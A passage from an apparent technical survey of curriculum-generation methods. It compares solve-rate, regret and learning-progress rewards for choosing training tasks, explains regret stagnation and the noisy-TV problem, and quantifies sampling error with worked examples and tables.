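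B and F score zero in every column, so the proposer has no incentive to move from impossible tasks towards ones just beyond the solver's reach. The same is true of PAIRED while its antagonist still fails at F. F can return to the curriculum only if the system tests it again after the solver has improved.

A suitable solve rate also doesn't show which skill a task exercises. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, calls the R-Zero reward an indirect and often unreliable guide to whether a question teaches the solver to use tools.

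### The cost of measuring solve rates

All of these scores depend on an estimate of p from a limited number of attempts. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of attempts. Because learnability is p(1 − p), the tasks with the highest learnability also have the largest standard errors for a given n. At a true solve rate of 0.5, ten attempts give a standard error of 0.16, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 attempts.

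R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with three to seven matching answers out of ten, shows what this means in practice. If a verifier checked the answers instead of a vote, tasks would pass the filter this often:

| True solve rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 62% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 7% |

The filter would reject maze D, whose true solve rate is 0.3, more than a third of the time. It would also accept some tasks that are too hard, and these errors add up when most proposals are too hard. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tasks have a true solve rate of 0.1 and the other 100 have a rate of 0.5. About 63 of the hard tasks and 89 of the medium ones would pass, so two in five of the accepted tasks would be much harder than intended.

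Rare successes are even harder to detect. A task that the solver completes once in 100 attempts on average looks impossible in 92% of eight-attempt trials. A designer needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

How much computation the extra attempts take depends on the setting. In the point-and-gate environment, ProCuRL used 16.4 million extra steps to measure solve rates for one million steps of training, and took 156 minutes instead of 20. Predicting p with the value function avoided the extra steps. Success fell from 0.84 to 0.71, though the uncertainty on each figure is about as large as the difference. The same kind of prediction made the regret estimates unreliable in JaxNav, so this method may not work when the solver sees only part of its surroundings.

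Fast simulators make it practical to measure difficulty directly. Rutherford and colleagues ran up to 25,000 levels in parallel on one graphics processor, and in Minigrid the search for learnable levels took 2.2 of every 37.9 seconds. But with four robots, a full SFL run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. Measuring difficulty takes more compute with language models, because each attempt requires generating a complete answer. R-Zero's filter alone requires 80,000 answers per round.

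Florensa and colleagues reused the attempts from the last round of training instead of running extra ones. Those attempts partly reflect an earlier version of the solver, so a goal that it reached half the time then may be easy for it now.

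## Randomness that keeps regret high

Regret excludes the impossible task B because nobody can do better on it than the solver. It should also exclude task C, calling a fair coin toss, for the same reason, since every strategy is right half the time. But in practice, a proposer can keep earning a high reward for C long after the solver has nothing left to learn from it.

### How a coin toss earns a high score

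Suppose the system tosses a new coin for every attempt, so that true regret is zero. PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. An antagonist that guesses four times is right at least once with probability 15/16, so the expected estimate is 15/16 − 1/2 = 0.44. The expected estimate is almost the same, 0.46, for the learnable maze D when both solvers have a solve rate of 0.3. But the estimate for D falls to zero as the two solvers master the maze, while the estimate for the coin stays at 0.44. Giving the antagonist more attempts increases the error, and with ten attempts the estimate is almost 0.5.

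Estimates that use a single solver have the same weakness. Maximum Monte Carlo stores the solver's best return on a level. After one lucky guess the stored return stays at 1, so the score is 0.5 even when the solver correctly predicts its average return of 0.5. Positive value loss averages about 0.25, because it counts the lucky guesses and sets the unlucky ones to zero. The newer estimate by Mead and colleagues also averages about 0.25, but it counts the unlucky guesses instead. Their derivation assumes a deterministic environment, where a solver that once did well could do well again by repeating the same actions, but repeating a lucky guess about a random outcome doesn't make it right again.

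A different problem arises if the coin's position is part of the task, so that one version always has heads, another always has tails, and the solver can't see which it has. Someone who knew the version would always be right, so the best achievable score on each is 1. A solver that calls heads with probability h has a regret of 1 − h on the heads version and h on the tails version. The larger of the two is at least 0.5, and equals 0.5 only when h = 0.5. This regret is real, so measuring it perfectly doesn't help. The random-password task, in which a hint reveals the password, is a language-model example of the same problem.

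More practice doesn't help the solver with the hidden coin, but seeing the coin would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues more generally that whether a learner can reduce its uncertainty depends on what data it can obtain. Some uncertainty remains after any number of examples from the usual source but disappears after a single example from another. A designer can therefore keep such a task and give the solver a way to find out the missing fact.

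The new toss's learnability score stays at its maximum of 0.25 forever, and noisy labels also get scores that are too high. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), which tests a measure of learning progress, uses four groups of images in which 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the label information is pure noise. A solver that has learned all it can will be right about 100%, 50%, 33% and 25% of the time, giving learnability scores of 0, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.19. A proposer using these scores would therefore keep choosing the noisy groups.

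The hidden coin can score zero on learnability by accident. A solver that always calls heads succeeds every time on the heads version and never on the tails version, so both have a learnability of zero. If it calls at random, both score 0.25.

### Reducible and irreducible regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves an identity that separates the two kinds of regret. For any mix of tasks:

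expected regret = (average score of the best single policy − solver's average score) + irreducible regret

The best single policy is the one that does best on the whole mix of tasks using only what the solver can observe. Training can remove the term in brackets. Irreducible regret is the regret this policy still has because it can't behave differently on tasks that look the same.

Take a solver that calls the hidden coin at random:

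| Share of tasks with heads | Best single policy's score | Reducible regret | Irreducible regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The total is the same in every row, although the solver has nothing to learn in the first row and could become perfect in the last. A proposer that receives only the total can't distinguish the rows. If the solver learns to call heads whenever heads is more common, the even mix then has the highest regret, and a regret-seeking proposer will favour it.

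Irreducible regret also weakens the guarantee that minimax regret provides on new tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that the solver's shortfall on tasks after training can be as large as the "irreducible regret gap", plus any error from imperfect training. The gap is the lowest worst-case regret the solver can achieve in training, minus the irreducible regret of the later tasks. If training includes the hidden coin and the later tasks are all learnable mazes, the gap is 0.5, so the solver could fail half the mazes without violating the guarantee.

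### Why learning stops at the regret bound

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting failure regret stagnation. Suppose a proposer can set either maze D or the hidden coin. D's regret starts at 0.7, so the proposer sets D and the solver improves. When the solve rate on D reaches 0.5, D's regret equals the coin's. Further progress on D can't lower the solver's worst-case regret, and the proposer has no reason to set D again, so the solver may stay at 50% on a maze it could master.

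The paper's own example is more extreme. In a T-maze, the solver walks to a junction and must turn left or right to reach a goal it can't see. It receives 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing averages 0, which is 1 below the best possible score, so its regret is 1. The proposer can also set ordinary mazes, which give at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. A regret-maximising proposer ends up setting T-mazes with the goal on the left and on the right equally often and never setting an ordinary maze, because even a solver that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9.

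Such a solver satisfies minimax regret, and so does one that guesses in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze. The two are equally good under this rule because it depends only on worst-case regret. Chance and the starting point of training determine which one the designer gets.

### Refining the objective

The proposed replacement is Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, or BLP. It applies the minimax-regret rule repeatedly, each time to the tasks that are left:

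1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which tasks the proposer uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those tasks. A situation here means the full history of what the solver has seen and done.
3. Set those tasks aside and find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret on the rest, changing its behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until every task has been used.

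In the T-maze example, the solver learns in the first round to guess at the junction, and this behaviour is then held fixed. The next round covers the ordinary mazes. The solver can tell these from T-mazes by how they look, so it can learn them without changing what it does in a T-maze.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each round keeps the original worst-case guarantee, leaves regret on the earlier tasks unchanged, and never raises the worst regret on the remaining ones. The worst regret can't rise because the old policy is still an allowed choice. The final policy may still not reach the lowest possible regret on the later tasks if some situations occur in both the later and earlier tasks.

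Requiring minimax regret afresh in every situation can destroy the original guarantee. Suppose a solver must bet $100 on whether it is in world A or world B, after seeing a clue that is right 99% of the time. Following the clue earns $98 on average in either world, $2 less than a solver that knew the answer would earn, so the regret is $2. If minimax regret is applied again after the clue appears, only the worst case counts, however reliable the clue is. The solver then bets on each world half the time, and its regret rises to $100. BLP avoids this by never changing behaviour in a situation that an earlier round has settled.

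### How ReMiDi works

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, is an algorithm that aims for a BLP policy. The version that Beukman and colleagues tested builds on the replay method PLR:

1. Run PLR for a fixed number of rounds, 1,000 in the mazes, and keep its buffer of levels.
2. Start a new, empty buffer.
3. For each candidate level, carry out the solver's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers as well, and compare what it would observe.
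4. Reject the candidate if its whole history matches that of an earlier level. Otherwise, add it to the new buffer if its regret is high enough.
5. Train on the new buffer, but update the solver only on the parts of each attempt that it could distinguish from the earlier levels.
6. After another fixed number of rounds, start the next buffer. When the last one is reached, stay with it.

The theory requires a separate policy in each round. The tested version trains a single network across all rounds, so it preserves earlier behaviour only approximately.

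### Results with planted guessing games

The simplest experiment had six one-step tasks. When all six looked different, ordinary minimax regret reached zero regret on all of them. When the tasks looked alike in pairs, it quickly reached the lowest possible regret on the worst pair and then stopped improving on the others. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three pairs.

Beukman and colleagues then compared ReMiDi with PLR in mazes, calculating regret exactly so that estimation errors could not explain the results. When half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on after its first buffer and did better. In another test, half of the levels blanked out everything the solver could see. PLR trained almost entirely on these levels, but its solver completed many ordinary test mazes, though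 fewer than ReMiDi's. Practice on tasks with irreducible regret can therefore teach the solver something that carries over to other tasks.

No such transfer happened in a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. In some levels the solver could see the correct lever, and it received a reward of 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest, the answer was hidden and the rewards were ten times as large. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, whereas regret is at most 2 when it is visible. On the hidden levels, both methods guessed correctly about once in 64 attempts, as expected. On the visible ones, ReMiDi was always right, while PLR failed because it had hardly ever practised them.

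The last experiment mixed a walking task for simulated robots with a guessing task worth plus or minus 10,000. The table shows average walking scores over ten random seeds:

| Robot | PLR | Minimax adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but the researchers designed every experiment to contain irreducible regret, often with high stakes for guessing. They acknowledge that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Often one policy could do well on every level, and the usual regret estimates were too inaccurate to consistently lead a proposer to the levels with the most irreducible regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

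### What ReMiDi assumes and costs

The guarantees apply to finite worlds, and only if every round reaches equilibrium. In the worst case, the full procedure needs as many rounds as there are tasks. Beukman and colleagues used four buffers in the mazes and two in the lever and robot experiments, and ran each for a preset time. The solver still spends the first stage on tasks that may teach it nothing, and a pool with many levels of irreducible regret could use up all the buffers before the useful tasks appear.

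ReMiDi must also determine whether a history could have come from an earlier level. This was easy in the experiments because the same actions always had the same effects. For random environments, Beukman and colleagues suggest making the random seed part of the level, so that each level becomes deterministic. But this turns the newly tossed coin task into the hidden coin task and raises its true regret from zero to 0.5, which creates a problem that ReMiDi must then remove. They also suggest training a model to estimate how likely a history is under the earlier levels.

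Comparing observations also works less well when the proposer can change how a task looks. The T-mazes varied in parts the solver couldn't see, so ReMiDi treated them as the same. But a language model can endlessly produce guessing games that differ only in colour or story, and each would count as a different task and could enter the next buffer.

### A newer test without planted guessing games

Similar symptoms can have another cause. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied PLR in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to levels with a low solve rate and low learnability. This resembles regret stagnation, but the paper did not establish that the regret was irreducible. It also reported signs that the solver was losing its ability to learn. The numbers inside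 the solver's network kept growing, and its predictions became worse at ranking good and bad outcomes.

They then limited the size of those numbers without changing PLR's selection rule, and the solver's average return rose substantially in the most complex setting. No change to the solver's training can remove irreducible regret, so at least part of the shortfall must have been reducible. A designer who sees regret stay high should therefore check the solver's training before concluding that the tasks are the cause. The study doesn't measure how much irreducible regret Kinetix contains, so it can't show how often the stagnation Beukman and colleagues describe occurs without planted guessing games.

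### When task selection distorts the odds

A solver can keep improving and still learn the wrong odds from the proposer's choice of tasks. Suppose the hidden coin shows heads in 70% of real cases. A regret-seeking proposer tends towards an even mix of heads and tails, because irreducible regret is highest there. Nothing in that mix rewards favouring heads, so the solver may score 0.5 on real cases, where always guessing heads would score 0.7.

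Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their example is a self-driving car that can't see black ice. If a proposer often sets icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn to expect ice and drive too slowly in good weather. The distortion does harm only when the solver can't work out the hidden fact from what it has already seen and has to act on how likely it is.

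This was tested in a game where the solver crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the solver can't see which. A correct apple is worth 3 and a correct banana is worth 10. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing it earns 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 3. If the proposer made the apple correct 80% of the time, the averages would be 2.4 and 2, and the solver would learn to choose the apple, which is the wrong choice at the original 70%.

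PLR kept changing the mix of fruit to find high-regret levels, and its solver did worst. Training on random levels kept the correct odds but rarely gave the solver an easy route to the last room, and its average return levelled off at about 1. The remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, was to have PLR choose only the rooms and to draw the correct fruit at its true odds. The solver trained this way learned to cross more rooms than the others.

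Naive grounding has a cost when the hidden fact affects the whole attempt. If ice is rare in reality, it is also rare in training, and the solver gets little practice on it. SAMPLR, the method proposed by Jiang and colleagues, lets the proposer choose icy roads but corrects what the solver learns from them:

1. PLR selects a track on which the solver has high estimated regret.
2. The solver chooses an action based on what it has observed so far.
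3. The system calculates the true odds of ice given those observations, and draws a new pattern of ice from them.
4. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, puts the new ice on the road, and carries out the action.
5. The solver trains on the result from the second simulator.

The solver therefore faces difficult situations more often than it would in reality, but the consequences of each decision follow the true odds. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the resulting policy makes the best decisions for those odds even in situations that rarely occur. Training on the real distribution guarantees good performance only on average.

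In the driving experiment, about 6% of the road had ice on average during ordinary training. The solvers then drove on Formula 1 tracks they had never seen. Each score is an average over ten runs:

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
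| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the true odds, so the extra practice on ice did not make its solver too cautious. Its lead was clearest on tracks with 40% and 60% ice. PLR showed its solver less ice than random selection did, which is the opposite of the distortion in the original example. Jiang and colleagues think this is because clear tracks allow higher scores and therefore more regret. A designer can't assume that a proposer will make rare dangers look more common.

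SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, along with the true odds or an estimate of them from data. The experiment used a perfect copy of the simulator, so it doesn't show how well a learned model would work. The proposer must also give every real possibility some chance of appearing. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-seeking proposer can break this condition by setting only tasks with irreducible regret. SAMPLR can correct the odds only on the tasks it trains on, so it doesn't help the solver with mazes that the proposer never sets.

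## The noisy TV problem and learning progress

The coin toss C keeps scoring high on regret estimates and learnability because both measure how well the solver does now, not whether it is improving. Researchers building curious agents ran into the same problem around 1990. Their agents choose where to explore, much as a proposer chooses which task to set, and a reward for surprise can trap them at any source of randomness. The oldest remedy is to reward improvement instead of surprise, and designers have since also used it to choose tasks.

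### Why static pays for ever

An agent may have to explore for a long time before it reaches anything its designer rewards. Curiosity methods give it an additional reward along the way. The agent trains a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong:

curiosity reward = (predicted next observation − actual next observation)²

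In principle, the agent goes where its model predicts badly, trains the model on what happens there, and moves on as the errors shrink and the reward shrinks with them. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that this fails wherever the world is partly random. The errors there never shrink, so the agent keeps earning a reward although its model has stopped improving.

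If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction for a fair coin is 0.5. That is off by 0.5 every time, so an agent rewarded for squared prediction error receives 0.25 per toss for ever. If the reward is surprise measured in bits, a coin toss gives 1 bit and a television that jumps at random between 32 channels gives 5. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that even an agent with a perfect model will seek out the most random events it can find. Errors can also be permanent in a world that isn't truly random, if the model is too simple or the agent can't see everything that matters.

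### The noisy TV experiments

This thought experiment is known as the noisy TV problem, and Burda and colleagues tested it literally. They placed an agent in a simulated nine-room maze, starting in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side, or do nothing, and it earned a point only for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

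The researchers then added a TV to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned drastically more slowly, but some still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough, perhaps because the goal's own reward could compete with the TV once they had found the goal.

Burda and colleagues built this maze because they had not seen the problem in ordinary video games. Agents trained on curiosity alone had outscored random play in at least 70% of the Atari games tested. A few months later, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) described a naturally occurring noisy TV in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player must cross many rooms to find points. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random times. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back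 and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it couldn't know whether its next step would take it through. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

### Remedies, and the noise that still defeats them

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: the model has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple, or training has failed to find a good predictor. Only the first is a good reason to explore, and each remedy is a different attempt to isolate it.

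One approach is to ignore whatever the agent can't control. A network learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and the world model predicts only the features that this network uses. Static on a distant screen doesn't help identify the action, so the network ignores it. But if the agent holds the remote control, a change of channel does help identify the action, so the features include the noise again. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes earlier experiments that confirmed this weakness by giving such an agent a remote.

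Random network distillation, or RND, changes what the agent predicts. A network with fixed random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The correct answer depends only on the observation, not on chance, so the error is large mainly for observations unlike those the second network has trained on. The doorway in Montezuma's Revenge stops producing a reward once both rooms are familiar, and RND's average score on the game was 8,152. RND can still fail on noise such as static, because every frame is new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the reward also fades as the second network learns to generalise.

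RND rewards rare experiences, whether or not the agent can learn anything from them. Once the agent playing Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect it did this because such dangerous moments were rare in its past experience.

Another remedy, surveyed in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022), is to store what the agent has seen in the current episode and reward only observations that take many steps to reach from those stored. Every channel on a TV is one button press away from the last, so channel surfing should earn little reward. But the system has to learn which observations are close together, and it may treat an endless supply of unfamiliar images as distant.

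Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The world model predicts both the next observation and the error that randomness is likely to cause in that prediction. The reward is the actual error minus this estimate. For the coin, that is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but noise still produces reward until the estimate is accurate. A related method trains several models and rewards differences between their predictions. With enough data, they all predict 0.5 for the coin and the differences disappear.

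*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compared these methods on a task in which a car moves around a valley. It divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers.

| What earns a reward | Noise that can still defeat it | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise |
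|---|---|---|---|
| Error on features the agent controls | Noise the agent can switch on | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in copying a random network (RND) | Observations that never repeat | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Distance from everything in memory | Images unlike any in memory | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | Noise the model can't yet estimate | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement between models | Noise with too little data for the models to agree | 91.2% | 61.0% |
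| Learning progress | Chance changes in the measured error | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was present. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small given that each figure averages five runs and the learning progress runs varied by about 15 points. Without noise, several other methods explored more.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's remedy in 1991 was to train a second module that estimates how large the world model's error usually is in each situation. The agent's reward is the change in this estimate:

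reward = expected error before the latest update − expected error after it

When a model predicts coin flips, its expected error settles at a constant and the reward for learning progress falls to zero. The reward is also zero when the model already predicts everything correctly. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the examples of a dark room and a screen of white noise, which are equally boring because neither allows further progress. On this account, how interesting something is depends on how steep the learning curve is.

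The 1991 experiment used a 100-state world that reacted to the agent partly by rule and partly at random. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The experiment had no agent rewarded for plain prediction error, so it doesn't measure how much the new reward improved on the one it replaced.

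Schmidhuber also proposed a variant, relevant to choosing tasks, in which a network learns the average change that training makes to the model's prediction in each situation. The reward is the absolute size of that average. Coin tosses move the prediction up and down, so the average change, and therefore the reward, is close to zero. If the system instead averaged the absolute size of each change, coin tosses would produce a reward for as long as the model kept adjusting to each one. A later version, from 1995, rewards the difference between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation (reviewed in Schmidhuber, 2010).

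Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, brought learning progress to robots with a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It divides the situations a robot can meet into regions and compares two averages within each region:

learning progress = average error in an earlier period − average error in the latest period

The robot mostly chooses actions in the region where this difference is largest. In *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues), the method led a real robot towards situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. Its activities became more complex over time, although nobody had programmed the sequence. Oudeyer (2018) suggests in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that curiosity may similarly organise children's development by creating a curriculum.

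### Learning Progress Monitoring

Measuring improvement directly means testing the model before and after it learns from an observation. Burda and colleagues chose not to do this in 2018 because such methods tended to be expensive and hard to scale. Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou and colleagues published in September 2025, avoids most of the cost with a second network. It works as follows:

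1. The world model predicts the next observation, and the system records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. An error model, trained on recent errors of the world model's previous version, predicts how large that version's error would have been in the same situation.
3. The agent's reward is the difference between the two.
4. At regular intervals, the system updates both networks.

reward = predicted log error of the previous model − actual log error of the current model

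If the error on a learnable event falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same reward, because halving the error always changes its logarithm by the same amount. For static, the two terms in the reward settle at the same average, so the rewards scatter around zero.

Hou and colleagues show that a simpler reward, computed by storing the old model and comparing it with the new one on the same observation, can be negative even when the model has learned from that observation. They also prove that their own reward is at least proportional to the information gained, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The proof assumes simple, independent noise. It also sets only a lower limit on the reward, so a less informative observation could still receive a higher reward than a more informative one.

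The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. One starting image was always followed by an exact copy of itself, and another by a random image of a different digit. LPM rewarded the two transitions about equally from the start, and both rewards fell to zero after roughly 150 steps. The method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to reach zero and gave the two transitions different rewards until then. A memory-based method gave the random transition a higher reward throughout.

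The second experiment used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no reward except curiosity. In one noisy version, a wall showed random pixels. In the other, doing nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. Without noise, the memory-based method did best with 1,276, though LPM was only about seven places behind, judging by its overall average. LPM therefore explored more with the noisy wall than without it, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large compared with some of the gaps between methods.

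LPM scored highest in four of six Atari games. In Space Invaders, adding noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9% and reduced the score of the method that had been best without noise to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

How much these gains matter depends on how noisy the world is. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared 24 curiosity-like rewards in simulated robots and a survival game, without adding a noisy TV. One was a progress reward that compares the current model with a slowly updated copy that lags about 2,000 updates behind. No reward was best everywhere, and plain prediction error was often competitive. On average over nine settings, exploring with it beforehand raised performance on a later task by 17.7% of a fully trained agent's score, compared with 20.1%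 for RND and 12.8% for features that the agent controls.

### Choosing tasks by progress

To use learning progress in a curriculum, a designer replaces the world model's error with the solver's score on each task:

learning progress = later solve rate − earlier solve rate

True learning progress is zero for the trivial task A, the impossible task B and, once the solver has reached its limit on it, the coin C. It is positive for the maze D while the solver is improving. The renamed maze E is harder to judge because, if practice on D carries over to E, E also shows progress even though practising E itself would add nothing.

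ALP-GMM, which Portelas and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to tasks described by numbers, such as the height and spacing of obstacles on a walking robot's path. After each attempt, it finds the most similar earlier task and measures progress as the absolute difference between the two scores. It then uses a Gaussian mixture model to group recent tasks with similar settings and progress into clusters, and draws more of the next tasks from clusters with more progress. It chooses a fixed share of tasks at random so that it can detect progress on kinds of tasks it has rarely chosen.

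Comparing single attempts works when scores are graded and fairly consistent. But if an attempt can only succeed or fail, two attempts at a task with a constant solve rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability score. The coin, with p = 0.5, would then show an average "progress" of 0.5 forever, more than any other task that isn't changing. ALP-GMM takes the absolute value before averaging, an order that Schmidhuber's variant avoided.

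There is some evidence that people choose what to learn in a similar way. Ten, Kaushik, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2021) let volunteers choose freely between learning activities of different difficulty, including one that was impossible to learn. Models of their choices fitted best when they included learning progress, and this finding inspired LPM. Progress was only part of the explanation, because the volunteers also used their current success rate to avoid activities that were too easy. We can't assume that a language model would choose this way without training, since *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a difference from humans in its title.

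MAGELLAN (Gaven et al., 2025) trains a language-model agent to predict its own learning progress. The agent reads a goal and estimates its chance of success, and training corrects the estimate after each attempt. The system keeps older versions of this predictor and measures progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one. For the coin, both estimates should settle near 0.5 and the difference near zero, because the predictor has averaged over many attempts.

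MAGELLAN can also estimate progress on goals the agent has never tried, because it uses results from goals with related descriptions. This makes it practical to search a very large set of goals, and in the experiments it was the only method that let the agent fully master a large set that changed over time. However, if a guessing game is described much like a learnable puzzle, MAGELLAN may wrongly predict similar progress on both until it has data from enough attempts at each.

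### How many attempts it takes to see progress

Progress is the difference between two measurements, so it contains the sampling error of both. Suppose the solve rate on maze D really rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the system makes 20 attempts before the change and 20 after it. The standard error of the measured gain is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20) = 0.15

The uncertainty is larger than the gain. The coin's solve rate never changes, but with the same number of attempts its measured rate moves up or down by about 0.13 on average.

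| Attempts before and after | True gain on the maze | Standard error of the measured gain | Coin's average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

With 20 attempts, a proposer that ranks tasks by absolute change would put the coin above the maze about 45% of the time. With 400 attempts, the maze's gain is about three standard errors and clearly larger than the coin's typical change.

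Keeping the sign helps because the coin's rises and falls then cancel over many rounds, but it doesn't help a proposer that picks the biggest apparent gain in each round. Among 100 coin games with 20 attempts before and 20 after, the largest apparent gain will typically be about 0.4, four times the maze's true gain. The more guessing games a proposer can invent, the more often one of them will have the biggest apparent gain.

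Making 400 attempts at every task is rarely practical with a language model. R-Zero's filter needs 80,000 answers in each round to cover 8,000 questions, and at 400 attempts per question, the same number of answers would cover only 200. Waiting longer between measurements gives the true gain time to grow, so fewer attempts are needed to detect it, but the proposer then acts on older information.

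Most methods instead combine evidence from similar tasks. Twenty tasks with 20 attempts each provide 400 attempts together, which is why Oudeyer and colleagues measured progress by region, ALP-GMM forms clusters and MAGELLAN trains a predictor. Pooling works only if the tasks in a group improve together. If one task is learnable and nineteen are coin tosses, a gain of 0.10 on the learnable task raises the group's average by only 0.005.

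### Slow starts and forgetting

Task F, which the solver has never solved, shows no progress and so looks the same as the impossible task B. Even after the solver starts to learn F, its first successes are too rare to show up reliably in a few attempts. Schmidhuber's 2008 description has the same limitation, since the agent loses interest in anything that its experience so far suggests will remain unpredictable. A task that needs long practice before any gain is visible can therefore disappear from the curriculum just before it would have become useful.

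Partial credit can reveal progress earlier, for example if the solver reaches more of F's checkpoints before it ever completes the task. Sampling some tasks at random, as ALP-GMM does, also means the solver may try F again after practice on other tasks has made it stronger. However, partial credit needs a scoring rule that tracks real progress, and random sampling will seldom pick F from a large set of mostly impossible tasks.

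Forgetting also makes learning progress misleading. If the solver's success rate on a maze falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while it practises something else, its learning progress on that maze is −0.3. A proposer that chooses tasks with the highest progress will then avoid the maze when the solver most needs to practise it. This is the main reason for using absolute progress, which gives the maze a score of 0.3, so the proposer chooses it again.

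A proposer trained to maximize absolute progress could earn reward indefinitely by making the solver forget a task and relearn it. If the solve rate fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and then recovered, the proposer would earn 0.6. With signed progress, the same cycle would earn nothing in total, because the changes over a whole run add up to the final solve rate minus the initial one.

Either version can detect forgetting only if the system keeps testing tasks that the solver has mastered. A mastered task shows no progress, so a proposer that selects tasks only by progress stops setting it and never measures the decline. Mixing in tasks from earlier rounds, as Florensa and colleagues did, avoids this, but the solver then spends some of its practice on tasks it can already do.

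## Rewarding the proposer for the solver's improvement

Two tasks with the same solve rate can differ greatly in what they teach. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to repair bugs that it had inserted into real software, and compared the tasks that different rewards favoured. A reward that peaked at a solve rate of one half often chose bugs that depended on obscure details of a software library. The solver occasionally fixed these by luck but learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Other bugs of similar difficulty involved common mistakes, such as a loop that runs one step too far.

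Rewarding learning progress doesn't fully solve this problem, because a solver can steadily improve at a skill that nobody needs. The designer can instead choose reference tasks that represent what the solver should become good at, and reward the proposer when practice on the proposer's tasks improves the solver's performance on the reference tasks.

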